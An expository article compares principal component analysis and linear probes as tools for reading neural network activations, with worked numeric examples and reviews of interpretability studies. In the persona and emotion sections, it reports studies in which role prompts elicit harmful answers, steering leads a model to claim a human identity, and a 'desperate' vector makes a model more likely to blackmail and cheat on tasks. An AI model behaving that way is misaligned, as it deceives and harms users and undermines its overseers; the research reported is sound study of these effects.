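# Linear probes and principal components as views of what a neural network represents

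## Activation vectors, principal components and linear probes

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing long intermediate lists of numbers called activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) and linear probing are two methods for studying what the network represents. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and researchers usually plot the first two or three. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict one property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations alone.

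Both methods are older than the language models people now use them on. Karl Pearson described PCA in 1901, as did Harold Hotelling in 1933. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces the use of PCA on neural networks back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied it to a small recurrent network as it processed sentences one word at a time. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

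Linear probes and principal components often give different results on the same activations. True and false statements may be completely mixed on a principal component plot while a probe separates them almost without error. Part of this difference is arithmetic and can arise in a layer with only two units.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A network works in layers. For every input each layer computes one number per unit, and the full list for one layer is an activation vector. A researcher can treat the list as a point in a space with one axis per unit: 4,096 units give 4,096 axes, and a few thousand inputs give a cloud of a few thousand points. Nobody can look at such a cloud directly, so linear methods pick a direction and collapse the cloud onto it. A direction v is a set of weights, one per unit. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up,

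v·a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ + …,

turns an input's vector a into a single number. PCA and probes both end in a choice of weights. They differ in how they choose.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words) and the network keeps one running vector for each token. Every layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Each part reads the running vector and adds its own output to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving aside a normalisation step, Barez and colleagues write its value after layer ℓ as

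h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h₀ is the token's starting vector. Whatever an early layer added stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Any property a researcher cares about therefore shares the vector with a great deal else.

A study must choose which token and layer to read activations from. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) wanted to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, a language model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token. They gave it 8,000 prompts, each containing a person's name, and recorded the residual stream after layer 8 at the last token of the name. The result was a table of 8,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Linear probes and principal component analysis both usually start from a table of this kind.

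### Principal component analysis

In a much smaller example table, a layer has two units, and the inputs are true and false statements in equal numbers. The average activation vector is (1, 1) for the true statements and (−1, −1) for the false ones. Within each class, the two units' activations are independent and normally distributed around their averages, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first unit and 0.2 for the second. The first unit varies so much because of something unrelated to truth, perhaps sentence length.

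PCA starts by subtracting the average activation vector from every point. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that this centring removes any arbitrary offset and makes the calculation measure how the points spread around their average. In the example, the overall average is already (0, 0).

The diagonal of the covariance matrix C holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries hold the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two units vary together. The first unit's variance is 10² + 1² = 101, where 10² comes from the scatter within each class and 1² from the gap between the classes, whose averages lie 1 either side of the centre. The second unit's variance is 0.2² + 1² = 1.04. The units are independent within each class, so their covariance comes only from the gap between the classes and is 1 × 1 = 1. The rows of C are (101, 1) and (1, 1.04).

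The variance of the cloud along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, a review of the method, show that the direction with the largest variance must satisfy Cv = λv. Such a v is an eigenvector of C, meaning that multiplication by C stretches it without turning it, and the stretching factor λ, the eigenvalue, equals the variance along v. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second is the direction of greatest variance among all those perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are as many components as units. (Statisticians often keep the name for the projected values and call the directions "loadings".)

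In the example, the eigenvalues solve λ² − 102.04λ + 104.04 = 0, where 102.04 is the sum of the diagonal and 104.04 is 101 × 1.04 − 1 × 1. They are 101.01 and 1.03. The first component is (0.99995, 0.010), which lies almost exactly along the axis of the first unit. Its explained variance, the share of the total variance that lies along it, is 101.01 / 102.04, or 99.0%.

By the usual standards that is an excellent summary. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common, if subjective, cut-off for deciding how many components to keep. They also prove that a plot on the first two components is the two-dimensional picture with the smallest total squared distance between the original points and their images. Such a plot can work very well when groups happen to differ in the ways the data vary most. In their example of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each, the first two components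 hold 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance and correspond to the overall size and the shape of a tooth. The plot sets apart a compact cluster that seems to be a single species of early mammal.

True and false statements in the example do not. Projected onto the first component, each class becomes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.0, and the two centres are only 2.02 apart. The best rule is to cut halfway between the centres. For any direction w, *Sparse Functional Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2020) gives the error of such a rule, and so the share of correct answers is

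accuracy = Φ( |w·d| / (2√(wᵀSw)) ).

Here d is the difference between the class averages, (2, 2). S is the covariance matrix within a class, with 100 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The fraction inside the brackets is half the gap between the projected class averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For the first component, which has 99% of the variance, the fraction is 2.02 / (2 × 10.0) = 0.101. Φ(0.101) = 0.54, so classifying along this component is 54% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

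The calculation of the components does not use the labels, so randomly reassigning "true" and "false" among the statements would not change them. The components do depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose the researcher collects only sentences of similar length, which reduces the scatter on the first unit from 10 to 0.5 but leaves the network and the class averages unchanged. The first component is then (0.74, 0.67), close to the direction of the line joining the two averages. It holds 94% of the variance and classifies the statements with 99.98% accuracy.

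Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of statements from fixed templates, such as a city being in a country, so that little besides truth would vary. On the first two principal components of the activations of two Llama-2 models, the true statements separated from the false. They normally used the activation vector at the closing punctuation mark. When they used the one at the last word instead, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, with every sentence about China in one cluster, true or false. For statements comparing numbers, they used only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, because the size of the numbers dominated the top components when smaller ones were included. Their plots are good evidence that these models' activations varied with truth when little else in the statements varied, but weaker evidence about how much activations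 vary with truth in ordinary text.

PCA also depends on the scale of each unit. Some analysts first divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation, so that all units have equal variance. In the original example, the first component then becomes an even mixture of the two rescaled units, holds only 55% of the variance, and classifies with 86% accuracy. Both versions are called PCA, so a reader of a projection plot needs to know which one produced it.

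Researchers can compute explained variance for any direction, including one that a probe has found. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured it for the truth direction at one layer of a language model on seven tasks. The truth direction explained between 0.49% and 29.30% of the variance, and in five of the seven tasks a direction perpendicular to it explained more. By contrast, the first principal component alone explains over 90% of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), so the lopsided proportions in the worked example are plausible.

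### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, collects labeled activation vectors, and uses one of several common methods to fit weights w and an offset b so that w·a + b predicts the label of each vector a. The fitted w is the probe's readout direction. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics paper that uses both PCA and probes, explains that PCA identifies directions of variation without concept labels, while a supervised probe tests how well the full representation predicts a concept.

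Logistic regression is the standard choice for a property with two values. It passes w·a + b through an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and picks the weights that make the true labels as probable as possible.

For a property that comes in degrees, such as a birth year, the usual choice is least squares, which minimises the total squared error of the predictions. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep the weights small. (This λ is a setting that the researcher picks and has nothing to do with eigenvalues.) Emneby and colleagues show that if one writes the weights in terms of principal components, the problem splits into one small problem per component, and the solution for each is

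weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n),

with n the number of examples. Plain least squares is the case λ = 0.

The mean-difference probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is d, the average vector of one class minus the average of the other.

Researchers score probes in three main ways. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it depends on the cut-off chosen between classes. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For instance, the neutrino paper's probe for errors in reconstructing a particle's direction reaches an AUROC of 0.925. For numerical targets, the usual score is R squared, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error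 to the variance of the target. It is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect probe.

Any of these scores can mislead if it is computed on the examples used for fitting. Emneby and colleagues scaled birth years to a variance of one, so their reported errors convert directly to an R squared of 0.93 for plain least squares and 0.75 for a ridge probe with λ = 10,000. But they fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts. With 4,096 free weights and 8,000 examples, least squares would reach an R squared of about 0.51 even if the target were random noise. Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes on 80% of a dataset and tested them on the remaining 20%, or on a different dataset.

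### The optimal readout

When both classes are bell-shaped clouds with the same within-class covariance S, theory supplies the best possible linear readout. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) states the classical result, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936:

w = S⁻¹d.

The formula divides the difference between the class averages by the noise. A unit on which the classes differ only a little gets a large weight if its noise is very low, but almost no weight if its noise is high. When the noise in two units is correlated, the inverse matrix also uses one unit to cancel noise in the other.

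The noise in the worked example is uncorrelated, so each weight is the difference between the classes on that unit divided by the unit's noise variance. The classes differ by 2 on each unit, so the first weight is 2/100 = 0.02 and the second is 2/0.04 = 50. The gap between the classes along w is w·d = 0.02 × 2 + 50 × 2 = 100.04, and the standard deviation of the noise along w is √(0.02² × 100 + 50² × 0.04) = √100.04 = 10.002. Half the gap is therefore 100.04 / (2 × 10.002) = 5.0 standard deviations, and the readout makes about three errors in ten million.

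The mean-difference direction omits the division. With w = (2, 2), the gap is w·d = 8 and the noise is √(4 × 100 + 4 × 0.04) = 20.0, nearly all of it from the first unit. Half the gap is 8 / (2 × 20.0) = 0.20 standard deviations, and Φ(0.20) = 0.58. The mean-difference probe therefore gets 42% of the statements wrong, even though its direction is exactly the difference between the class means.

The other scores follow from the same gaps, with true and false coded as +1 and −1 for R squared and the weights scaled to length 1:

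| Direction | Weights | Share of variance | Accuracy | AUROC | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (1.00, 0.01) | 99% | 54% | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Mean difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 51% | 58% | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Second principal component | (−0.01, 1.00) | 1% | 99.9995% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Optimal readout | (0.0004, 1.00) | 1% | 99.99997% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The optimal readout is nearly perpendicular to the first component and nearly parallel to the second. With only two units, a plot of both components would lose no information. But a real layer has thousands of units, and a plot will often leave out a component with a hundredth of the first one's variance.

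Marks and Tegmark explain S⁻¹ as rescaling the space until the noise is equally large in every direction, which is called whitening, and then taking the ordinary mean difference. Dividing the example's first unit by 10 and its second by 0.2 moves the class averages to (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, −5), with a standard deviation of 1 on both units. The classes are now ten standard deviations apart, almost entirely along the second unit. Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression finds this same direction when the classes are bell-shaped with a shared covariance and the data is unlimited. So on the same activations, logistic regression can score nearly 100% while the mean difference without whitening scores 58%.

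Ridge regression connects least squares and the mean difference. In the example, the labels have almost the same covariance with the first component (1.01) as with the second (0.99), but least squares divides these by variances of 101.01 and 1.03, which gives the second component about 96 times the weight of the first. A penalty with λ/n = 100 adds 100 to both variances and brings their ratio much closer to 1. The weights then shift back towards the noisy unit, and accuracy falls to 62%. As the penalty grows without limit, the ridge direction approaches the mean difference. Dividing by the variance has no apparent drawback in the example because the noise is known exactly. With a finite sample, the researcher has to estimate the variance, and dividing by a small, badly estimated value can exaggerate a chance correlation.

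Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) gave several simple classifiers increasing numbers of principal components from ResNet-18, an image classifier. In the first half of the network, a rule that assigns each image to the nearest class average stopped improving after about 100 components. A linear support vector machine, which fits its weights to the labels, kept improving as they added lower-variance components. The nearest-average rule, like the mean-difference probe, does not account for which directions vary little.

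*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that mean-difference probes had practically the same AUROC on the first 64 components as on the full activations, so it restricted its other probes, including logistic regression, to those 64. The paper reports that this did no material harm in its case, but the performance of mean-difference probes is generally unreliable evidence of how other probes will be affected. In the worked example, dropping the second component lowers the mean-difference probe's accuracy by only four points, from 58% to 54%, but lowers the optimal readout's by 46 points.

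This does not make S⁻¹d the better description of how the classes differ. CS 221M's *Probes*, a set of university lecture slides, illustrates this with made-up data on students taking a final exam. Those who pass tend to have higher grades and to have handed in more assignments, and the two measures are correlated. Logistic regression separates those who pass from those who fail best along a direction of higher grades and fewer assignments, because subtracting one measure cancels variation it shares with the other. The mean difference points towards higher grades and more assignments. The logistic regression direction predicts well who will pass, but a professor who wanted more students to pass would be unwise to discourage homework because of it.

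Three questions about the activations need separate answers: what varies most across the collected inputs, what a linear probe can read, and what the network uses to produce its output. In the example, the first unit varies most, and a linear probe can read truth almost perfectly by using the second. The example doesn't show what the network uses. The next layer might read the second unit, read the first, or multiply both by zero, and the averages and covariances would be the same in every case. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations while the network runs and watch the output.

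## The case for starting from the largest principal components

Researchers who start from the largest principal components assume that what a network mainly represents accounts for much of the variance in its activations. They expect the largest components of trained networks to be more informative than the first component in the worked example, which held 99% of the variance but barely separated true statements from false ones. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where a tuning dimension is a property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge, that explains much of the variation in a group of neurons' responses. Biologists often needed decades of trial and error to find one, and Dey and colleagues hoped that PCA and similar methods would find them automatically in artificial networks.

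PCA needs no labels, so it can reveal structure nobody thought to look for. It is also less likely to produce a false positive. A probe with thousands of weights can fit even random labels on its training examples, but the first principal component doesn't depend on the labels. If 400 activation vectors are randomly labeled, 200 "true" and 200 "false", the AUROC along that component falls between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time, so a clear separation on a projection plot is unlikely to occur by chance. Testing a probe on new examples catches the same error, but probes also have more settings for a researcher to try until something works.

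### Belief states

The best evidence for the view comes from small transformers trained on artificial data, for which theory predicts what the network should represent. The data come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a probability for each hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule as symbols arrive. One such process, Mess3, has three hidden states, each most likely to emit a different symbol. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only two dimensions, so each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

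In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and ran PCA on its residual stream. The projection at the end of the network closely matched the predicted fractal. They also found a second fractal, with a different and unexpected shape, between the attention module and the MLP.

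They then worked out where it came from. In a full Bayesian update, the effect of one symbol depends on the others, but an attention module adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token. The natural estimate of that kind is

belief = π + Σ (belief given only the token at position s − π),

where π is the belief before any symbols arrive and the sum runs over all positions s so far. This equation reproduces the second fractal. It also predicts that attention should fall by a constant factor with each step back in the sequence, and the trained network's attention closely followed the prediction (in one run the factor was 0.55). Nobody could have trained a probe for the second fractal beforehand, because nobody had its formula. Piotrowski and colleagues sometimes rotated the component axes slightly to line them up with the theory, but a rotation leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged.

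### Factored representations

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked how a transformer represents several hidden processes at once. They ran five in parallel: three Mess3 processes, which emit one of three symbols at each step, and two "Bloch Walk" processes, which emit one of four. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state. At each step, they merged the five symbols into one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The transformer received only the token numbers, with no sign that each token stood for five symbols.

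A network could represent its beliefs about such processes in two ways. Suppose there are two processes with two states each. Let p be the probability that the first is in its state A, and q the probability that the second is in its own state A. A joint code stores the probability of every combination: pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). These four numbers add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored code stores only p and q, in two perpendicular directions. It loses no information as long as the two beliefs are independent, because the four joint probabilities can then be calculated from p and q.

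For the five processes, the joint code has 3⁵ = 243 numbers, which vary in 242 dimensions. The factored code needs two dimensions per process, or 10 in total.

Linear regression cannot distinguish the two codes. In the small example, p is the sum of pq and p(1 − q), so a linear readout can recover it perfectly from either code. Shai and colleagues recovered the beliefs about all five processes with linear regression, but they point out that this doesn't show which code the network uses. They distinguished the codes by variance instead, counting how many principal components, starting from the largest, were needed to explain 95% of it. The count should be 10 for the factored code and 135 for the joint code, which has 242 dimensions, many with very little variance.

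Before training, the activations needed about 100 components. Early in training the count dropped below the factored prediction, then settled at 11. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint code, so this result alone cannot show that the network would learn the factored code if both fit. Shai and colleagues also trained networks with up to 480 dimensions, which had ample room for both codes, and got similar results.

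Shai and colleagues also tested whether each process has its own perpendicular subspace, which a count of 11 does not show. For each process, they varied its symbols while holding those of the other four fixed, then ran PCA on the resulting activations to get a set of directions. If the five sets are perpendicular, the sum of their dimensions equals the number of dimensions they occupy together; if they share directions, the sum is larger. At the start of training, each process alone used about as many dimensions as all five together. By the end, the sum had fallen to 14 and the combined number was 12, so the sets were close to perpendicular. The overlap between the first two components of each process also fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes.

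This requires the beliefs about the processes to stay independent once the tokens are known, but the processes themselves can depend on one another. Shai and colleagues got a factored code again when they linked the five processes in a chain, so that each depended on the ones before it.

Random noise breaks that requirement. Suppose two hidden coins are each equally likely to show heads or tails, and a token records both faces, but half of the time a random token replaces the true one. If the token "heads, heads" arrives, the probability that both coins show heads rises from 0.25 to 0.625, and the probability of each other combination falls to 0.125. Each coin now has a 0.75 probability of heads. Multiplying these gives 0.5625, which is lower than the true 0.625 because the token is either genuine for both coins or random for both. A factored code stores only the two 0.75s, so it loses the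 correlation between the coins.

Shai and colleagues added noise of this kind to their five processes. At every noise level, the network first dropped to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When 20% of the tokens were random, it stayed near 10. With more noise, it later used more dimensions and its predictions improved. They conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factored codes, even when this makes predictions somewhat less accurate. But the factored part may bring most of the improvement in prediction, in which case gradient descent would learn it first even without such a bias.

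This is very strong evidence for the largest components, because theory gave two possible numbers in advance and the count matched one of them. But the experiment suits PCA unusually well. The tokens contain only the symbols of the five processes and the added noise, so no unrelated feature, such as sentence length, adds to the variance. Results for older recurrent networks were less clear. In narrow ones, 10 components again held 95% of the variance, but in wider ones the variance spread out more gradually, even when the network had no room for the joint code. The variance curve is therefore informative when it bends sharply at the predicted number, but hard to interpret when it is smooth.

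### Image classifiers

In networks that sort images into classes, a process called neural collapse aligns the largest principal components with what the network has learned. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described and named it in 2020. It appears when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. In the last layer before the output, the activation vectors of each class move towards their average. The class averages move until they are equally far from the overall average and equally far from each other, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron when there are four classes.

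With C equally common classes, the averages then span C − 1 dimensions, which hold all the variance in equal shares. For two classes, a single component along the line between the two averages holds 100% of the variance. In the worked example, this would correspond to training removing the scatter of 10 on the first unit, so that the first principal component and the mean difference point in the same direction. For ten classes, there are nine components with 11% of the variance each, so a plot of the first two shows only 22%. Because all nine are tied, the order in which PCA lists them depends on tiny leftover differences. Together they separate the classes perfectly, but none of them has to correspond to a single class.

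Neural collapse concerns the last layer and the classes the network learns to output, so it gives no reason to expect other properties to appear in the largest components. It also fits language models poorly. Llama-2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each of which is a class when the model predicts the next token. A regular arrangement of that many class averages needs 31,999 dimensions, but the model's residual stream has 4,096.

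In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked whether principal components explain the earlier layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, better than individual units, which researchers often use to explain such networks. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components hold 80% of the variance, while reaching the same share takes 2,782 units. They then tested ablation, which removes directions from the activations while the network runs. In most layers, ablating the highest-variance components lowered AlexNet's accuracy more than ablating the highest-variance units. They also showed 22 people pairs of visualisations, one with images ordered along a component or unit and one with the images shuffled. In every layer, people on average picked out the ordered version more reliably for components than for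 units.

The ablation result is weaker support than it first appears. The first 42 components contain more variance than any 42 units by construction, so removing them changes the activations more and, unsurprisingly, does more damage. The experiment is a good reason to prefer components to single units as a compact description of AlexNet, but it doesn't compare two directions with equal variance, or a large component with a small one that a probe can read.

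### Personas and emotions

No theory lists in advance what a large language model should represent, so finding unexpected structure is more useful there. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the characters that chat models can play, including the default, a helpful Assistant. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as tutor and ghost, they collected 1,200 answers by asking 240 questions under each of five role prompts. Another language model judged which answers were fully or partly in character. Lu and colleagues then averaged the middle-layer activations of these answers for each role, keeping full and partial role-play separate. This produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model, and PCA on them needed only 4 to 19 components to reach 70% of the variance.

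In all three models, the first component ran from characters like the bard, trickster and ghost to roles like the evaluator, analyst and consultant. The roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Lu and colleagues then projected the average activations from answers the models had given without any role onto the components. The default Assistant lay 3% of the way in from the edge of the range on the first component, and between 27% and 50% of the way in on the next nine. The default answers were not used to compute the components, so PCA had found the contrast between Assistant-like and other characters without any label for it.

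To test this interpretation, Lu and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. They mostly steered along the difference between the average of the role vectors and the default Assistant, pointing toward the Assistant, and called this direction the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in each model. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. Two directions at that angle are far from identical, but they are much closer than two random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues report that the Assistant Axis and the first component worked about equally well for steering.

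Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the Assistant made the models safer on 1,100 prompts that use a role to elicit harmful answers. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

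Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention on Qwen and Llama, called activation capping. It changes the activation vector only when its value along the axis falls below a chosen minimum, and then raises it to that minimum. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of general ability. The axis clearly affects behaviour, though most of the evidence concerns the mean difference and supports the first component because the two are similar.

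The persona components are also prominent partly because of how Lu and colleagues prepared the data. They averaged over answers to the same 240 questions, which removes most differences between answers other than the role. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. PCA on the ordinary responses might therefore have found a different largest component.

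Researchers have found similar structure for emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) computed vectors for emotion concepts in a language model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first principal component of these vectors correlated at 0.81 with ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is). Psychologists have long used the same two dimensions to describe human emotions. Steering with the vector for "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail and to cheat on tasks, and steering with the vector for "calm" made both less likely. This experiment used vectors for single emotions, so it did not test the principal components themselves.

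*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* also reports steering Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models along valence and arousal axes, each a combination of principal components. Steering along either axis steadily shifted the emotional tone of the generated text, and steering along arousal also changed how often the models refused requests or flattered the user. But the study chose the combinations with ridge regression, so the axes are closer to probes built from principal components than to components found by PCA alone.

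### Agreement with a probe

A projection plot and a probe can also lead to the same conclusion. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) recorded activations at the last token of one correct and one incorrect answer to each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. On held-out examples, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.914 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.915 for Qwen2.5-7B. In PCA plots from the middle layers where probes did best, correct and incorrect answers were clearly separated along the leading components. The "hallucinations" were wrong answers supplied by the benchmark, so the result concerns how the models represent false text rather than how they produce it.

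Aiersilan says that PCA mirrors what the linear probe detects, since both are linear. But the plot shows only two directions and the probe for Llama could use all 4,096, so the two could have disagreed. It is also unclear how closely they agreed, because Aiersilan judged the plots by eye. Computing the AUROC along the first component would have measured the agreement.

### Limits that proponents accept

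PCA may not isolate a property in its own component, even when that property accounts for much of the variance. Dey and colleagues (2020) built a layer of 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase (whether an edge runs from dark to light or light to dark). With either three or six components, PCA recovered frequency and phase but not angle. Independent component analysis, a related method whose directions need not be perpendicular, recovered all three. Dey and colleagues also expected to find seven properties in the first layer of InceptionV1, a real image classifier. PCA found five of them, and independent component analysis found all seven.

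When researchers name the components, they regain some of the freedom that PCA removes. Dey and colleagues warn that viewers of a visualisation are more likely to notice the change they hope to see. Lu and colleagues named their persona components by inspecting the roles at each end, and put question marks after their names for the third component. They also recommend using the mean difference instead of the first component when repeating their work on a new model, because the first component may not be the one that matters for the Assistant there.

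Shai and colleagues could assign directions to each process only because they had built the processes and could vary them one at a time. They write that without that knowledge, researchers will need new tools to find such subspaces. Their count also stops at 95% of the variance, so it would have missed the truth direction in the worked example.

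## The case for asking what a trained linear probe can read

Researchers who start from linear probes hold that a property is present in usable form when a linear readout can recover it from the activations, even if the property accounts for little of their variance. Their main argument is that a linear probe does the same calculation as each unit in the next layer, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·a + b, before any nonlinear step. A property that a probe can read is therefore also available to the next layer, provided training gives some unit suitable weights.

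In the worked example of true and false statements, a unit with weight 0 on the first activation and 1 on the second would receive about +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. The first activation's variance of 101 would not affect the unit's input. A larger weight on the second activation would not make the classes easier or harder to separate, because it would multiply the gap between them and the noise by the same factor.

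The variance of activations can change without changing the network's output. Suppose we make the first unit's activations 100 times smaller and the next layer's weights on that unit 100 times larger. All later activations stay the same, and an unpenalised linear probe can read truth just as well. But the first principal component now lies almost exactly along the second unit and separates the statements almost perfectly. Transformers allow such rescaling less freely because their normalisation step divides the activation vector by its overall size, so shrinking one large unit would make the others larger.

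### Probes as thermometers

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. According to information theory, a later layer cannot contain more information about the input image than the earlier layer it is computed from. They began by asking why later layers still make classification easier.

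They answered that the form of the information matters as well as the amount. They compared a photograph of a lion with a page of hexadecimal code for the same image. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone on the savannah recognize the lion in time. A network that classifies images likewise has to turn pixels into a form its final linear layer can use.

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to predict the class from the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The probes had an error of 99% on the input, 94% after the first of 16 blocks and 31% after the last. The error rose only once between blocks, by one percentage point. Training directly rewards linear separability only at the last layer, so the steady improvement before it is a by-product.

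Part of the improvement could come from later probes having more weights. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (one feature measured across the whole image) over all positions, but the number of channels still grew from 256 to 2,048 with depth. The number of weights cannot explain the whole trend, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

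### The architectural argument

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that a transformer's architecture forces some of its features into a linearly readable form. They assume that:

- each layer adds its output to the residual stream;
- attention passes information from one token to another through a linear map, and another linear map, the unembedding, reads the final residual stream;
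- the same weights apply at every position and in every context;
- the unembedding's output directly gives the scores for each possible next token.

A feature is called "communicable" if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and a linear interface can recover that value. The main theorem is that the information about each such feature lies in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. For example, mentioning Paris in one sentence and Marseille in another should contribute to the same "France" direction.

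If a linear interface recovers the feature from the activation vector h, there is a fixed weight vector w for which w·h depends only on the feature's value. Two contexts with the same value give the same w·h, so the difference between their activation vectors is perpendicular to w. The interface therefore reads the feature along the same direction, w, in every context.

The definition of a communicable feature already assumes that a linear interface can read it, so the theorem does not show that architecture forces a network to store any particular feature in a linearly readable form. An MLP starts with a linear map, but its nonlinear step can combine several readable features into one that no linear probe could have read beforehand. Saurez and colleagues also exempt features that work through nonlinear gating, as in the part of attention that determines which tokens to attend to.

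Their experiment supports the conditional version. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output layer with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, where guessing would give about 1%. In some runs the network still arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe then succeeded. So the answers don't have to be linearly readable when the output layer is nonlinear, though they can be. They do have to be when it is linear, because otherwise the network could not give the right answers.

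Saurez and colleagues also predicted that the activation vector for a class name, such as "mammal", could serve as a readout direction without any training on examples. In LLaMA3-8B, this method sorted descriptions into six animal classes with 84% accuracy and emotional sentences into six emotions with 52%, compared with about 17% for guessing. In GPT-2 Small, its accuracies were 25% and 17%. All four of the method's accuracies are somewhat inflated because they come from the best attention head for each task.

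Earlier theories explained linear structure through the training objective. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that their results apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Saurez and colleagues' argument uses attention maps, which are present in every layer, so their theorem also covers the middle ones. But it doesn't explain why linear structure is clearer there than in the last layer, and Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem.

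### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover those values. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, because when a layer has more features than dimensions, a readout for one feature also picks up some of the others.

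The number of dimensions a layer needs depends on m, the total number of features, and k, the largest number active at once. For a nonlinear decoder, that number grows like k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts need roughly k² log m dimensions, so doubling k roughly quadruples the requirement instead of doubling it. Both requirements grow only logarithmically with m, so a layer can hold exponentially more linearly readable features than it has dimensions.

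A layer may store too many features for its largest components to show, which is a good reason not to rely on them. If a layer stores 100,000 independent features, each contributes 0.001% of the variance on average, and a plot of two components cannot show most of them.

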